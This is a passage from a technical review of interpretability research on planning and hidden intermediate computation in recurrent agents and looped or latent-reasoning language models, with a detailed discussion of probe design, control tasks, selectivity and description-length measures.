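When the channels for two directions are active at the same square, they suppress each other, and the slightly stronger one soon shuts off the other. In a level with two equally good routes, one route faded within a few steps. After the team removed the weights that connect the two directions, both routes stayed active.

The account also led to a successful repair. The DRC had failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15 squares, however much thinking time it got. Activation in the path channels faded as a path grew longer. If each copy to the next square kept 90 percent of the activation, for example, only about 21 percent would be left after fifteen squares. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels of up to 25 × 25 squares without retraining. Larger multipliers could make the activations chaotic.

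### Probes compared with channels

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) edited the channels directly and compared the results with the best-case scores from the earlier probes.

| What the researchers edited | Share of tests in which the agent took an alternative action |
|---|---|
| Box directions, through the probe | 82.5% |
| Box directions, through the channels | 86.3% |
| Agent directions, through the probe | 20.7% |
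| Agent directions, through the channels | 53.2% |
| Channels for the next move | 98.9 to 99.7% |

The difference for boxes is small enough to be chance, but the channels are much more effective for the agent. According to the study, this is because the probes gave weight to channels that are correlated with future moves but don't influence them. Probes are fitted to predict accurately, which doesn't require leaving such channels out. The scores for the next-move channels are less informative about planning because these channels feed almost directly into the choice of action.

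The channels also contain information that the probes' labels leave out. Two boxes may have to cross the same square at different times and in different directions, but a label for the next push off that square can only describe the first push. The network keeps the second push in a separate long-term channel, which is most informative about moves ten to fifty steps ahead, and transfers it to a short-term channel once the first box has passed. A probe that predicts its labels perfectly could therefore still miss part of the plan.

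Probing nevertheless revealed most of the important features before the circuit study did. It showed that the plan consists mainly of box directions, and the examples decoded with the probes suggested that the plan grows from both ends. The circuit study explains how this happens and identifies which weights to change to affect it.

The detailed analysis covers one network. Four others trained from different random seeds developed similar path channels and extension kernels, and most of them also developed the same mutual suppression. Twenty-one of the 96 channels have no clear meaning. The account doesn't explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why slightly changing the shape of an obstacle or moving the agent by one square sometimes changes which plan the network chooses.

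### Other agents and other games

Most of the evidence comes from DRC networks playing Sokoban. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a ResNet and in a DRC that plays Mini PacMan, but leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

Recurrent agents without repeated ticks can build up a plan over several moves. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained ConvLSTM agents on Sokoban with only one pass through their layers per move. They applied probes like those of Bush and colleagues to a two-layer and a four-layer network, setting the probes so that about 93 percent of the moves they predicted were correct. The four-layer network's decoded plan started out more complete, but the two-layer network's caught up over the next few moves, and the two networks performed almost equally well. Because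 the board changes between moves, this is less direct evidence of continued calculation than the tests on a fixed board.

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained GRU agents to find food and water and avoid predators in a 96 × 96 grid where they could see only their surroundings. Linear decoders predicted an agent's position better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps ahead. But these agents had an auxiliary head that predicted their current position, and its error was also used to train the network. When agents were trained without the head, decoding was no better than chance and they performed worse in large arenas. The result therefore doesn't show that reward alone produces a decodable plan in this game.

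A probe that decodes a whole plan can compute part of that plan itself. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses this in grid worlds with a decoder that predicts every step at once, because a decoder that predicted steps one at a time could use earlier predictions to work out later ones. The single-square probes in Sokoban avoid the problem because each takes in too little of the board to compute a route.

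In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested whether teams of AI research agents could rediscover the Sokoban results. They gave the agents the trained network and the main research question, but withheld the findings and blocked internet access. Du and Chung divided the original paper into 11 findings, and the agents recovered an average of 8.33 of them over three runs. The agents did best at probing, had more trouble with interventions, and failed to discover that plans grow from both ends. This isn't a fully independent replication, because the original paper may have been in the underlying language models' training data.

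### Planning, search or something else

There is strong evidence that the DRC plans, by the definition that Bush and colleagues use. It forms sequences of future pushes, abandons routes that run into walls, and changes its behaviour when researchers edit those sequences. Its weights also contain part of a model of the game, because the extension kernels encode where a box ends up after a push and the negative activations encode where it can't go.

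Some definitions restrict planning to agents with an explicit world model, which would exclude the DRC. But having an explicit model doesn't guarantee that accurate predictions guide an agent's choices. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) found that agents with such models could earn high rewards in simple control tasks even when their models predicted poorly. When they removed the learned reward, value and policy components from one agent, TD-MPC2, and planned with its model alone, the reward dropped sharply in two tasks with image inputs.

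It is less clear whether the DRC searches. The 2024 study found no values for alternative plans. The circuit study found rival path segments and a mechanism for choosing between them, and Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) compare the strength of a path to an internal value function. Targets add positive activation and obstacles add negative activation. Both spread along the path, and the network selects the strongest path.

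Path strength doesn't measure expected reward, however. Each move reduces the reward, so of two routes that are otherwise equally good, the shorter one earns more. The researchers started the DRC with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing two squares. The DRC chose the longer route. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The DRC normally chooses short routes because they take fewer updates to complete, and the first complete route tends to suppress the others.

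Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) regard this difference from the training reward as harmless and call the DRC a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. The 2024 definition requires search to choose the plan with the highest predicted value. Under that definition, the evidence supports a weaker description, in which the network generates competing routes, discards blocked ones and usually keeps the first to reach a target. On most levels, that rule and a search for the highest reward would select the same route, so solve rates alone can't distinguish them.

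## Language models that compute in repeated hidden steps

The Sokoban agent runs its layers three times before each move, and some language models do something similar before each word. An ordinary language model passes text through a fixed series of layers and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. On hard problems it usually writes out its steps first (a "chain of thought"), so anyone can read the intermediate results. Two newer designs keep these steps hidden. One repeats the same layers several times before producing a token, and the other feeds a hidden vector back as the next input instead of a written word.

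Both designs are recurrent, but the argument about what a hidden state must keep is weaker here. A GRU can't reread a sum, whereas these models can access the question again at every step, so they could answer correctly while carrying very little information from one step to the next.

### One block of layers, many loops

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters. It has three parts:

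e = P(x), s_i = R(e, s_{i−1}), p = C(s_r)

The "prelude" P encodes the text x in two layers. The block R has four layers and runs r times. It starts from a random state and receives the encoded text e in every loop. The "coda" C uses two more layers to turn the last state into a probability for each next token. In training, r varied at random around an average of 32, and the error was backpropagated through only the last eight loops.

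Training gave no individual loop its own target, which fits the question well. But Huginn learned to predict every token in 800 billion tokens of text, much of it code and mathematics. Wherever a text spelled out a calculation, the subtotals were targets too. This trained Huginn to write subtotals, but whether it also computes them when it must answer immediately is an open question.

Huginn's accuracy suggests that it mostly doesn't work through intermediate steps in its hidden loops. When it could write out its steps, it solved none of the grade-school word problems in GSM8K with one loop and about 35 percent with 32. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, made it answer directly, and its accuracy rose only from 3.1 percent with four loops to 4.9 percent with 32. Going beyond 32 loops didn't help.

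### Looking for the 6 in 2 × 3 + 1

Lu and colleagues also looked for intermediate results inside the loops. If Huginn works out 2 × 3 + 1 in order, 6 should become prominent in an early loop and 7 in a later one. The theory doesn't predict which loops, since two small operations could happen anywhere in the sixteen the team used.

Their main readout was the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to a hidden state from the middle of the computation and ranks all tokens by score. A second version, the coda lens, passes the state through the coda first. Neither requires extra training, so unlike a probe, neither can learn to do the sum itself.

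Huginn answered 19 percent of the 2,000 questions correctly. The team analysed 67 of these correctly answered questions, in which the subtotal and the answer were different single digits. On average, both numbers rose quickly in the ranking over the first few loops, with the answer ahead of the subtotal. The paper describes the answer as consistently ahead, but it also reports, without explaining this, that the two swapped places at around loop 6 in most examples.

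The only baseline was the word "the". Any digit should outrank "the" after a prompt made up of arithmetic questions with numerical answers, so the rise of the 6 isn't good evidence that Huginn had multiplied 2 by 3. A digit unrelated to the calculation would have been a better comparison. The lack of order is also weak evidence against step-by-step work, because the team plotted only one reading per loop, and a model that did both operations within a single pass through the four layers would show no order between loops.

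### Why two readings of the same state disagree

Lu and colleagues got very different results from the lenses depending on where in the loop they applied them. After the fourth layer, the logit lens produced words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens produced digits from the same state. After the first layer, the logit lens produced digits and the coda lens produced words such as "answer" and "clarification".

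Part of the explanation is that, during training, the coda receives states only from the fourth layer and the output layer receives states only from the coda, so neither learns to handle states from elsewhere. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found that in many looped models each layer settles to its own fixed point. The state after the first layer then stays much the same from loop to loop but differs from the state after the fourth, so a readout that works at one layer can fail at another in every loop.

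### Small looped models with known steps

The evidence of ordered steps is much clearer in small models trained on tasks with one correct state per step. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, gave looped models a shuffled list of links that join sixteen nodes into a ring. The models had to name the node they would reach after a given number of hops. From node 3, a four-hop walk might pass through 11, 6 and 2 and end at 9. Training used only the output after the last loop.

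If a model with eight loops takes eight hops in order, it should reach one new node per loop. Linear probes found roughly this pattern in all three networks examined, although the first hop took about two loops and a later loop covered two hops. A model with four loops took several hops per loop. The same kind of probe on an untrained model scored within one percentage point of chance.

In one of the eight-loop networks, the output layer also gave the current node after each of loops four to seven, with a probability that rose from 0.53 to 1.00. It almost never gave a node the walk had already passed, though probes could still read such nodes for about two more loops. In most other networks, the output layer failed to track every hop even where probes succeeded. Sesodia and colleagues suggest this partly explains the weak result for Huginn, since Lu and colleagues fitted no probes. Huginn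 was also trained with a varying number of loops, which may have kept it from settling on a fixed number of steps per loop.

To test whether the model uses these states, the team copied in the hidden state from a walk that began elsewhere on the same ring. In two of three networks, a copy made after the second loop or later always produced the other walk's answer. This shows that the answer depends on the copied state, but that state could contain more than the current node. If only the node mattered, a state copied from a different ring should make the model continue from that node along its own ring's links, but this happened in only one of five networks.

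Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, got a clearer result on a task where a model follows a series of relations from one entity to the next. They trained two looped designs on final answers alone. In the first, the output layer decoded the current entity from the state at the answer position after every loop, even on chains longer than any in training. When the researchers replaced that state with one from another example, the model usually applied the original example's next relation to the new entity, so the next step used the entity in that state.

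The second design keeps successive entities at different positions in the text, where a value can remain readable after the model can no longer use it. After some extra loops, the output layer still identified an early entity in 97 percent of cases, but the model's score for the next step had fallen from 0.65 to 0.04. Adding one fixed direction to the state raised the score to 0.70. The later steps evidently depend on the entity having a particular form, which neither a probe nor the output layer detects.

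Both studies trained on chains of many lengths, so most intermediate states were also correct answers to shorter questions. The LSTMs of Ebrahimi and colleagues benefited from the same overlap. This overlap may explain why the output layer can decode the intermediate steps at all, and there is much less of it in ordinary text.

### Puzzle solvers trained on finished solutions

Other small recurrent models learn puzzles without language training. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) explains that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) learned hard puzzles from about a thousand examples with no written steps, and that the later Tiny Recursive Model uses a single two-layer network that alternately updates a hidden state and a proposed answer. Their training target is a whole solved grid, which is far more informative than one number. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026)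 notes that HRM was also trained with deep supervision. This method compares the output with the solution at several points during the computation, so even early states have to resemble a solution.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports tests of HRM on Sudoku, mazes and a set of visual puzzles. Linear probes could decode selected task variables from its recurrent states, but removing the directions the probes had found reduced performance about as much as removing random ones. HRM may store the variables in several places, or the probes may have found information that the model doesn't use.

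### A subtotal in a pretrained model

Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, used stricter controls than Lu and colleagues to look for a subtotal in another pretrained looped model, Ouro-1.4B, which runs its layers up to four times. In one problem, Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and uses 13, so the subtotal is 60 and the answer is 47. A model that computes the steps in order should represent 60 before it represents 47.

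Merin found no readable subtotal at the point where the answer begins. At the next position, where Ouro already had the answer's first digit, a probe could read the last digit of the subtotal after loop 4. The probe was 21 percentage points more accurate than separate copies of the problem's numbers could explain. In another experiment, changing "gave" to "took" in the story shifted the readable combination of the numbers from a sum towards a difference, so Ouro had done more than mix them indiscriminately. But when the last step is 60 − 13 = 47, a probe could also get the subtotal, 60, by adding 13 back to the finished answer.

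Editing the state gave inconclusive results. Replacing the part that encodes the subtotal changed the written digit as predicted in about 4 percent of cases. Replacing a random part of the same size did so in 0.3 percent of cases, and replacing the part that encodes the answer did so in 91 percent.

Ouro's training may discourage it from producing a subtotal in one loop and the answer in a later one. According to *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), Ouro is trained to predict the next token at the end of every loop. When the next token is the answer, a loop that ended ready to output the subtotal would increase the training error.

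### Hidden vectors that replaced written steps

Models that feed hidden vectors back as input fit the question less well, because most first learned from written steps. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced this method, called Coconut, using the small language model GPT-2. They first trained the model on full written solutions, then removed the first step, then the first two, and so on. For GSM8K, they replaced each removed step with two hidden vectors and computed the training error only on the remaining text.

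For example, a solution might be written as 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16, 8 + 16 = 24. After the first step is removed, the model is trained to write "8 × 2 = 16" with help from the hidden vectors, which directly encourages them to encode the 8. Hao and colleagues found that applying the output layer to the first vector often produced possible intermediate values. They also measured how much it mattered to remove the steps in stages.

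| How GPT-2 learned GSM8K | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written steps kept | 42.9% |
| Steps removed in stages, hidden vectors added | 34.1% |
| Steps removed in stages, blank "pause" tokens added | 24.1% |
| Steps removed in stages, nothing added | 21.6% |
| Answers only | 16.5% |
| Answers only, hidden vectors added | 14.4% |

The hidden vectors helped on GSM8K only with the written steps, but some models barely depend on their vectors. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reports that disturbing Coconut's vectors had little effect on its reasoning. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* reports that Coconut and a related method, CODI, could reach the same answers on logic problems without the vectors.

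In CODI, one model learns both to write its steps and to answer after six hidden vectors. An added training term pulls its state just before the answer towards the state it has after writing the steps. Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues, in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, tested such a model on the sum above, phrased as a story about a growing team. The output layer showed 8 on the third vector, 16 on the fifth and 24 on none of them. With one step per vector, the three numbers would have appeared on the first, second and third vectors. The researchers attribute the missing 24 to the written solutions used in training, which left out the last step.

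The model does use these two values. Swapping in vectors averaged over other problems with the same subtotals left accuracy unchanged, while vectors for different subtotals lowered it. For example, if the fifth vector is changed to stand for 20 instead of 16, the answer should become 8 + 20 = 28. Such edits produced the predicted answer much more often than random vectors did, but still not very often, perhaps because the question still implied the original answer. When the team blurred the numbers in the question, the model almost never answered correctly. Restoring the hidden vectors raised accuracy to about 20 percent, compared with 55 percent normally, and vectors from other problems with the same subtotals worked equally well.

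However, training on written steps doesn't guarantee a full hidden sequence of intermediate values. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a small CODI model to multiply a running value by each new input, add 1 and keep the remainder after dividing by 50. For example, the inputs 4, 7 and 3 give an intermediate value of 29 and a final answer of 38. With two steps, the output layer could decode the 29 from all six hidden vectors. But when they corrupted the 7, restoring the correct state repaired the answer only at the start of the hidden sequence and on the first vectors. With four or more steps, only the last one or two intermediate values were reliably readable.

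Liang and Pan attribute this to how far the task lets a model treat different histories as the same. If the next input is 10, the running values 3 and 8 both lead to 31, so the model no longer needs to distinguish them. With a prime number instead of 50, only an input of zero merges values this way. Both accuracy and the number of readable steps declined in that case. Liang, Jin and Pan trained looped models on final answers alone and found similar behavior on the remainder task with 50. The models solved longer chains than those in training, but their early intermediate values were only weakly readable.

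## How the decoder's design and training change what is recovered

Lu and colleagues applied two lenses to the same hidden state in Huginn, and one produced digits while the other produced words, although both used only the model's own layers. Fitting a probe involves more choices, including its complexity, its prediction target, the activations it reads and the examples it learns from. Each choice can raise or lower the score, even when a stop-gradient keeps the decoder from changing the network.

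### When the probe does the computing

Suppose a hidden state stores two bits, a and b, in separate entries, and the four combinations are equally common. The network uses each bit on its own and never compares them. A researcher fits a probe to predict whether a differs from b.

A linear probe bases its prediction on w₁a + w₂b + c. Each bit is 1 in half of the cases where the two differ and in half of the cases where they match, so neither bit is any use by itself, and the best fit sets both weights to zero. The probe then gives a probability of 0.5 every time and is right 50 percent of the time. (A hand-placed boundary could get three of the four combinations right, but minimizing the usual squared or logistic error doesn't lead to it.)

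A non-linear probe needs only two units, max(0, a − b) and max(0, b − a). Their sum is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match, so the probe is always right, but it does the entire comparison itself.

*Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) reports a similar result with linear probes and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are small networks with at least one layer of non-linear units. Some of the probes' labels came from formulas, such as the variance of a stretch of data. The MLPs reached their ceiling at the embedding, a projection of the raw input, because they could undo the projection and apply the formula themselves. Linear probes scored about 30 to 42 percent at the embedding, where chance was 25 percent, and gained 2.9 to 34.5 percentage points after a later layer, whose contribution was not visible in the MLP scores.

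Non-linear probes can also recover information that researchers have tried to remove. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) subtracted from a model's activations everything that a linear map could predict from chemical composition, then tried to decode average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. Linear regression had an R² of about zero, as expected. Gradient-boosted trees, a non-linear method, reached 0.68 to 0.95 by using non-linear traces that the subtraction left behind.

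### When a linear probe misses what the network holds

Suppose a network stores a quantity as the length of a two-entry vector, while the vector's direction depends on something else. The value 3 might appear as (3, 0), (0, 3), (−3, 0) or (0, −3), and the value 1 as (1, 0) or any of its rotations. If all directions are equally common for each value, the vectors for each value average to (0, 0), and a linear probe can do no better than always predicting the mean. Its R² is zero, even though squaring the two entries, adding them and taking the square root gives the quantity exactly.

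Small GRUs can use encodings of this kind. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained GRUs to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them. The symbols are training targets, but the hidden state between reading and repeating has to hold all of them. The team looked for a separate set of directions in the hidden state for each position in the sequence, and tested each set by replacing its contents with those from another sequence. The swaps changed the output as intended 91 to 100 percent of the time in networks with 512 or 1,024 units, but never in networks with 48 or 64 units, although these smaller networks repeated at least 95 percent of sequences perfectly.

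The small networks stored each position at a different scale, so any one direction mixed several positions. Edits that accounted for the scale worked 83 to 87 percent of the time. These were interventions, but a linear probe also uses fixed directions, so it would probably have mixed positions too.

A low linear score can also come from the way the probe receives its input. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tried to recover a map of a grid from the activations of the language model GPT-OSS-20B. On 11 × 11 grids, an MLP identified 75.7 percent of squares correctly and a linear probe 39.1 percent, and the paper concludes that the model encodes the map non-linearly. But each probe received an activation vector h together with the coordinates x and y of the square it had to classify. For class k, the linear probe's score was therefore

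w_k · h + u_k x + v_k y + c_k

The activation adds the same amount to the "agent" score on every square, so a new grid can raise or lower that score everywhere but can't move the predicted agent from one square to another, even if the model stores the agent's coordinates linearly. A separate linear probe for each square would not have this limitation, so the gap between 39.1 and 75.7 percent is weak evidence about how the model encodes the map.

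One compromise is a limited non-linear probe. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) argues that a family of probes should give the same results when a network's coordinates change in ways that leave its computation intact. For linear changes of coordinates, probes that can use every square and every product of two entries meet this condition, but probes limited to squares of entries do not. A probe with squares and products would recover the squared length in the example above, which is enough to identify the value. But it could also calculate whether a differs from b, as a + b − 2ab, so it can still do some of the computing itself.

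### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe with many weights can also succeed by memorising. To measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, for parts of speech. They then gave each word in the vocabulary one random tag, used wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. Grammar can't help with this control task, so the probe has to memorise each word's tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

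| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large MLP could have reached much of its score by recognising words. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably improve selectivity. Comparing selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2 percent) than on its second (96.6 percent), but they were more selective on the second (31.4, against 26.0 on the first).

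*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such a control task doesn't resemble language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal model only memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its method would rank as the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption in control tasks that random labels are unrelated to what the activations encode. But a word's random tag still depends on the word's identity, which activations often encode.

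For recurrent networks, the larger problem is that control tasks detect a probe that memorises labels but not one that computes the answer itself. Suppose the hidden state holds twenty bits, including a and b, and the control task gives a random label to each of the roughly one million combinations. The two-unit probe can't memorise those labels and scores about 50 percent on them, but still scores 100 percent on whether a differs from b. Its selectivity is as high as it can be for a yes-or-no question, even though the network never compared the bits. Fitting the same probe to the raw inputs and to an untrained network would be a better test.

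*Excess Separability* (2026) probes language models for signs that they saw a test in training. In addition to a random-label control, it requires comparing the probe with the strongest classifier that researchers can build from surface differences between the two sets of questions.

Giving each word a random label is also a poor control for recurrent networks, because their vocabularies are often tiny. The bracketed sums of Hupkes and colleagues use about two dozen symbols, so any probe that can read the latest symbol would be able to predict its random label. Position in the sequence is a more relevant shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for it in probes that predict which hidden states from a written solution lead to the right answer when copied into another run. States from early positions succeed more often, so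 a probe could do well by recognising position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled version, so position alone doesn't explain their performance.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the baseline for judging a probe. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares the real result with the spread of results from random labels and from random directions, because a single random labelling can be unusually easy or hard.

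### Description length

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the same accuracy can be different evidence depending on how complex a decoder is needed to reach it. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) combine accuracy and complexity in one score. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels. The score is the number of bits Alice must send for Bob to recover all the labels, and a good probe lets her send fewer.

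In the online version, Alice sends the labels in blocks, and both of them fit a probe to the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block. With K possible labels and blocks ending at t₁, t₂ and so on, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(labels in block i + 1 | hidden states)

where p_i is the probe fitted to the first i blocks. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, and the first 100 cost one bit each. If a probe fitted to those 100 gives each remaining correct label a probability of 0.9, the other 900 labels cost 137 bits and the total is 237. If it gives them a probability of only 0.6, the total is 763. Two sets of hidden states could differ this much even if a probe fitted to all 1,000 labels were equally accurate on both.

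The variational version adds the bits needed to describe the probe's weights to the bits needed for the labels. Voita and Titov applied it to ELMo, using an MLP with two hidden layers and the control task from Hewitt and Liang. Without a probe, sending the tags would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
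|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

At layer 0, which represents each word without its context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, so its selectivity was negative. The real tags still had the shorter code, because the probe needed a simpler rule to predict them. The online version gave similar results, and code lengths changed much less than accuracy when Voita and Titov varied the probe's size.

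They also interpret the difference between the online length and the error of the fully trained probe as the length of the probe's description. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) supports this interpretation by proving that a measure of this difference is an upper bound on the description length of a network's trained weights. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) combines description length with a control task, on the expectation that a good probe will shorten the code for the true labels but not for the control labels.

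Measuring description length doesn't solve the two-bit problem either. A small probe needs only a few examples to learn to compute whether a differs from b, so the labels have a short code whether the network or the probe computes the comparison.

### Limiting how much a plan decoder can plan

A decoder for a whole plan needs more capacity than one for a single bit, which makes it harder to keep the decoder from computing the plan itself. The decoder in the 2026 study of GPT-OSS-20B is a small transformer that reads three activation vectors and outputs the agent's next ten moves. The study addressed the problem partly by having the decoder predict all ten moves at once.

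The researchers also compared decoders with one, two and four layers. They scored each by prefix accuracy, the share of cases in which the first N moves were all correct. From activations recorded after the model had written out its reasoning, the one-layer decoder predicted the next move correctly 50.6 percent of the time and the two-layer decoder 66.5 percent. The four-layer decoder did not consistently improve on the smaller ones. The researchers argue that if the decoders were computing the routes themselves, larger ones should have done consistently better.

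That is some evidence, but a larger decoder can also do worse because it overfits. The study had 3,000 training examples, and the decoder's first projection alone has nearly three million weights. Training the four-layer version on more data would help separate the two explanations.

The baseline is also easy to beat, because moves in a grid tend to repeat. The two-layer decoder predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3 percent of cases from activations recorded before the reasoning, compared with 0.1 percent for choosing among four directions at random. If an agent continued in the same direction 60 percent of the time, always guessing five moves to the right would succeed in about 3 percent of cases. A decoder trained on the grid itself, without the model's activations, would be a stricter comparison.

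### What the probe has to predict

A future event can be predictable from present facts unrelated to any plan. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) probed language models completing rhyming couplets. At the end of the first line, linear probes could predict the word that would end the second line, about eight tokens later. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. However, the last word of the first line already limits the possible rhymes, so a probe could succeed by decoding only that word.

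A decoder can also infer one label from another. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, tried to decode a path that a language model could have taken but didn't. If only a few paths are possible, a probe that identifies the chosen one can find the other by elimination, so its success wouldn't show that the model encoded the untaken path. In an early version, the probe was right on 2 percent of paired examples, compared with 19.5 percent for a baseline that used only the text and the choice. Sion then built pairs of tasks with the same choice and the same two alternatives, but changed which alternative continued. Accuracy was 52.1 percent, not reliably above the 50 percent expected by chance.

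The form of a probe's target can matter as much as its content. Bush and colleagues also trained probes to predict which action the Sokoban agent would take one to ten steps ahead. These probes read an entire layer and had 10,240 weights, but they did only slightly better than the same probes on the raw board. The much smaller probes for single squares worked well, apparently because the network organises its plan by place rather than by time. A researcher who had tried only the action probes might have concluded that the network encoded hardly any plan.

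Coarse classes are usually easier to decode than exact values. If a probe estimated a running total between −50 and 50 with a typical error of 2, it would get the sign right about 98 percent of the time, but rounding its estimate would give the exact integer only about one time in five. When Bush and colleagues simplified their labels to whether a push would happen, ignoring its direction, the scores rose only a little, which suggests that the network also encodes the direction.

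*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) compared both kinds of target in a language model trained on text with eight hidden states. The best linear map to an ideal observer's probabilities had an R² of 0.49. Choosing the most likely state from that map was correct 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent for the ideal observer. For a control model, R² was low but state accuracy was still above chance, so reporting accuracy alone would have made the two models look more alike than they were.

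### Where and when the probe reads

A probe that reads only an LSTM's hidden state can miss content that the output gate keeps in the cell state. In other designs, researchers can read the wrong vector without noticing. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) explains that each block of Mamba, a recent recurrent architecture, returns its own output separately from the sum of the earlier blocks' outputs. Saving only that sum gives the state from one block earlier. The relative difference between that state and the correct one was 31 percent in the middle of the network and over 90 percent at either end.

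Information can also be spread over several layers. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on a repeating pattern of two random bits followed by a third that shows whether they differ. An observer who doesn't know where the pattern starts can have 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. A linear map recovered these beliefs from all the layers joined together, but not from the final layer alone. By the final layer, the network no longer needs to distinguish beliefs that lead to the same output.

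Joining layers gives the probe more weights and lets it add up partial results that the network never combines. Reading a larger part of a board has the same drawback. Bush and colleagues widened their Sokoban probes to as much as 7 × 7 squares. Without their raw-board comparison, a high score from such a wide probe could have come from the probe's own calculations.

Several layers may tie for the best probe score, though researchers often report only one. Jiang tested transformers, LSTMs, GRUs and other networks on the nesting depth of brackets, and in every architecture two to four consecutive layers had perfect probe scores. In Mamba, a later intervention reduced the network's accuracy above chance by 12 to 14 percent when one of two tied layers was chosen, but had no effect on it when the other was. Jiang therefore uses the earliest layer that scores within half a percentage point of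 the best.

The first few steps of a sequence can distort a probe's score in either direction. If a network reads independent random numbers with an average of zero, the latest number alone explains 1/t of the variance in the running total after t numbers. A probe that uses only the latest number therefore has an R² of 1 at the first step, 0.5 at the second and 0.1 at the tenth. Including early steps can thus raise the score of a network that barely remembers anything. It can also lower the score of a network that takes time to recover from an arbitrary starting state. Dropping these steps helps, but a separate score for each step is more informative.

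### Examples, classes and scores

Too few examples or too strong a penalty on large weights can make a probe miss information, as in the river study, where the snow probe's weights all went to zero. Too weak a penalty lets the probe fit noise, and choosing the penalty on the test data inflates the score. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) chooses the penalty using only the training data, then checks that the procedure succeeds with a feature that contains the answer and fails with random noise or shuffled labels. If the procedure failed with the feature that contains the answer, its failure on real activations would be only weak evidence that they lack the information.

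Ma and Rui tested each rhyme probe on 200 couplets, so an accuracy of 50 percent has a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

A probe can score well overall while failing completely on rare classes. For box pushes in Sokoban, Bush and colleagues' raw-board probe had an F1 score of 0.96 for "never" and zero for up, down and left. Jiang probed networks for the number of open brackets in Python code, where a few counts are far more common than the rest. Overall accuracy and balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, differed by as much as 55 percentage points.

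A common remedy is to repeat the rare examples during training, but this can make the probe predict the rare class too often. Suppose an activation narrows the agent's position to nine equally likely squares. A probe trained on the natural frequencies would label all nine "open", because each has a one in nine chance of holding the agent. If the researcher repeats the agent squares until they are as common as open ones, the probe labels all nine "agent". It then finds the agent every time, but only 11 percent of its "agent" labels are correct. The map probes for GPT-OSS-20B were trained this way, and they often marked several squares around the agent's true position.

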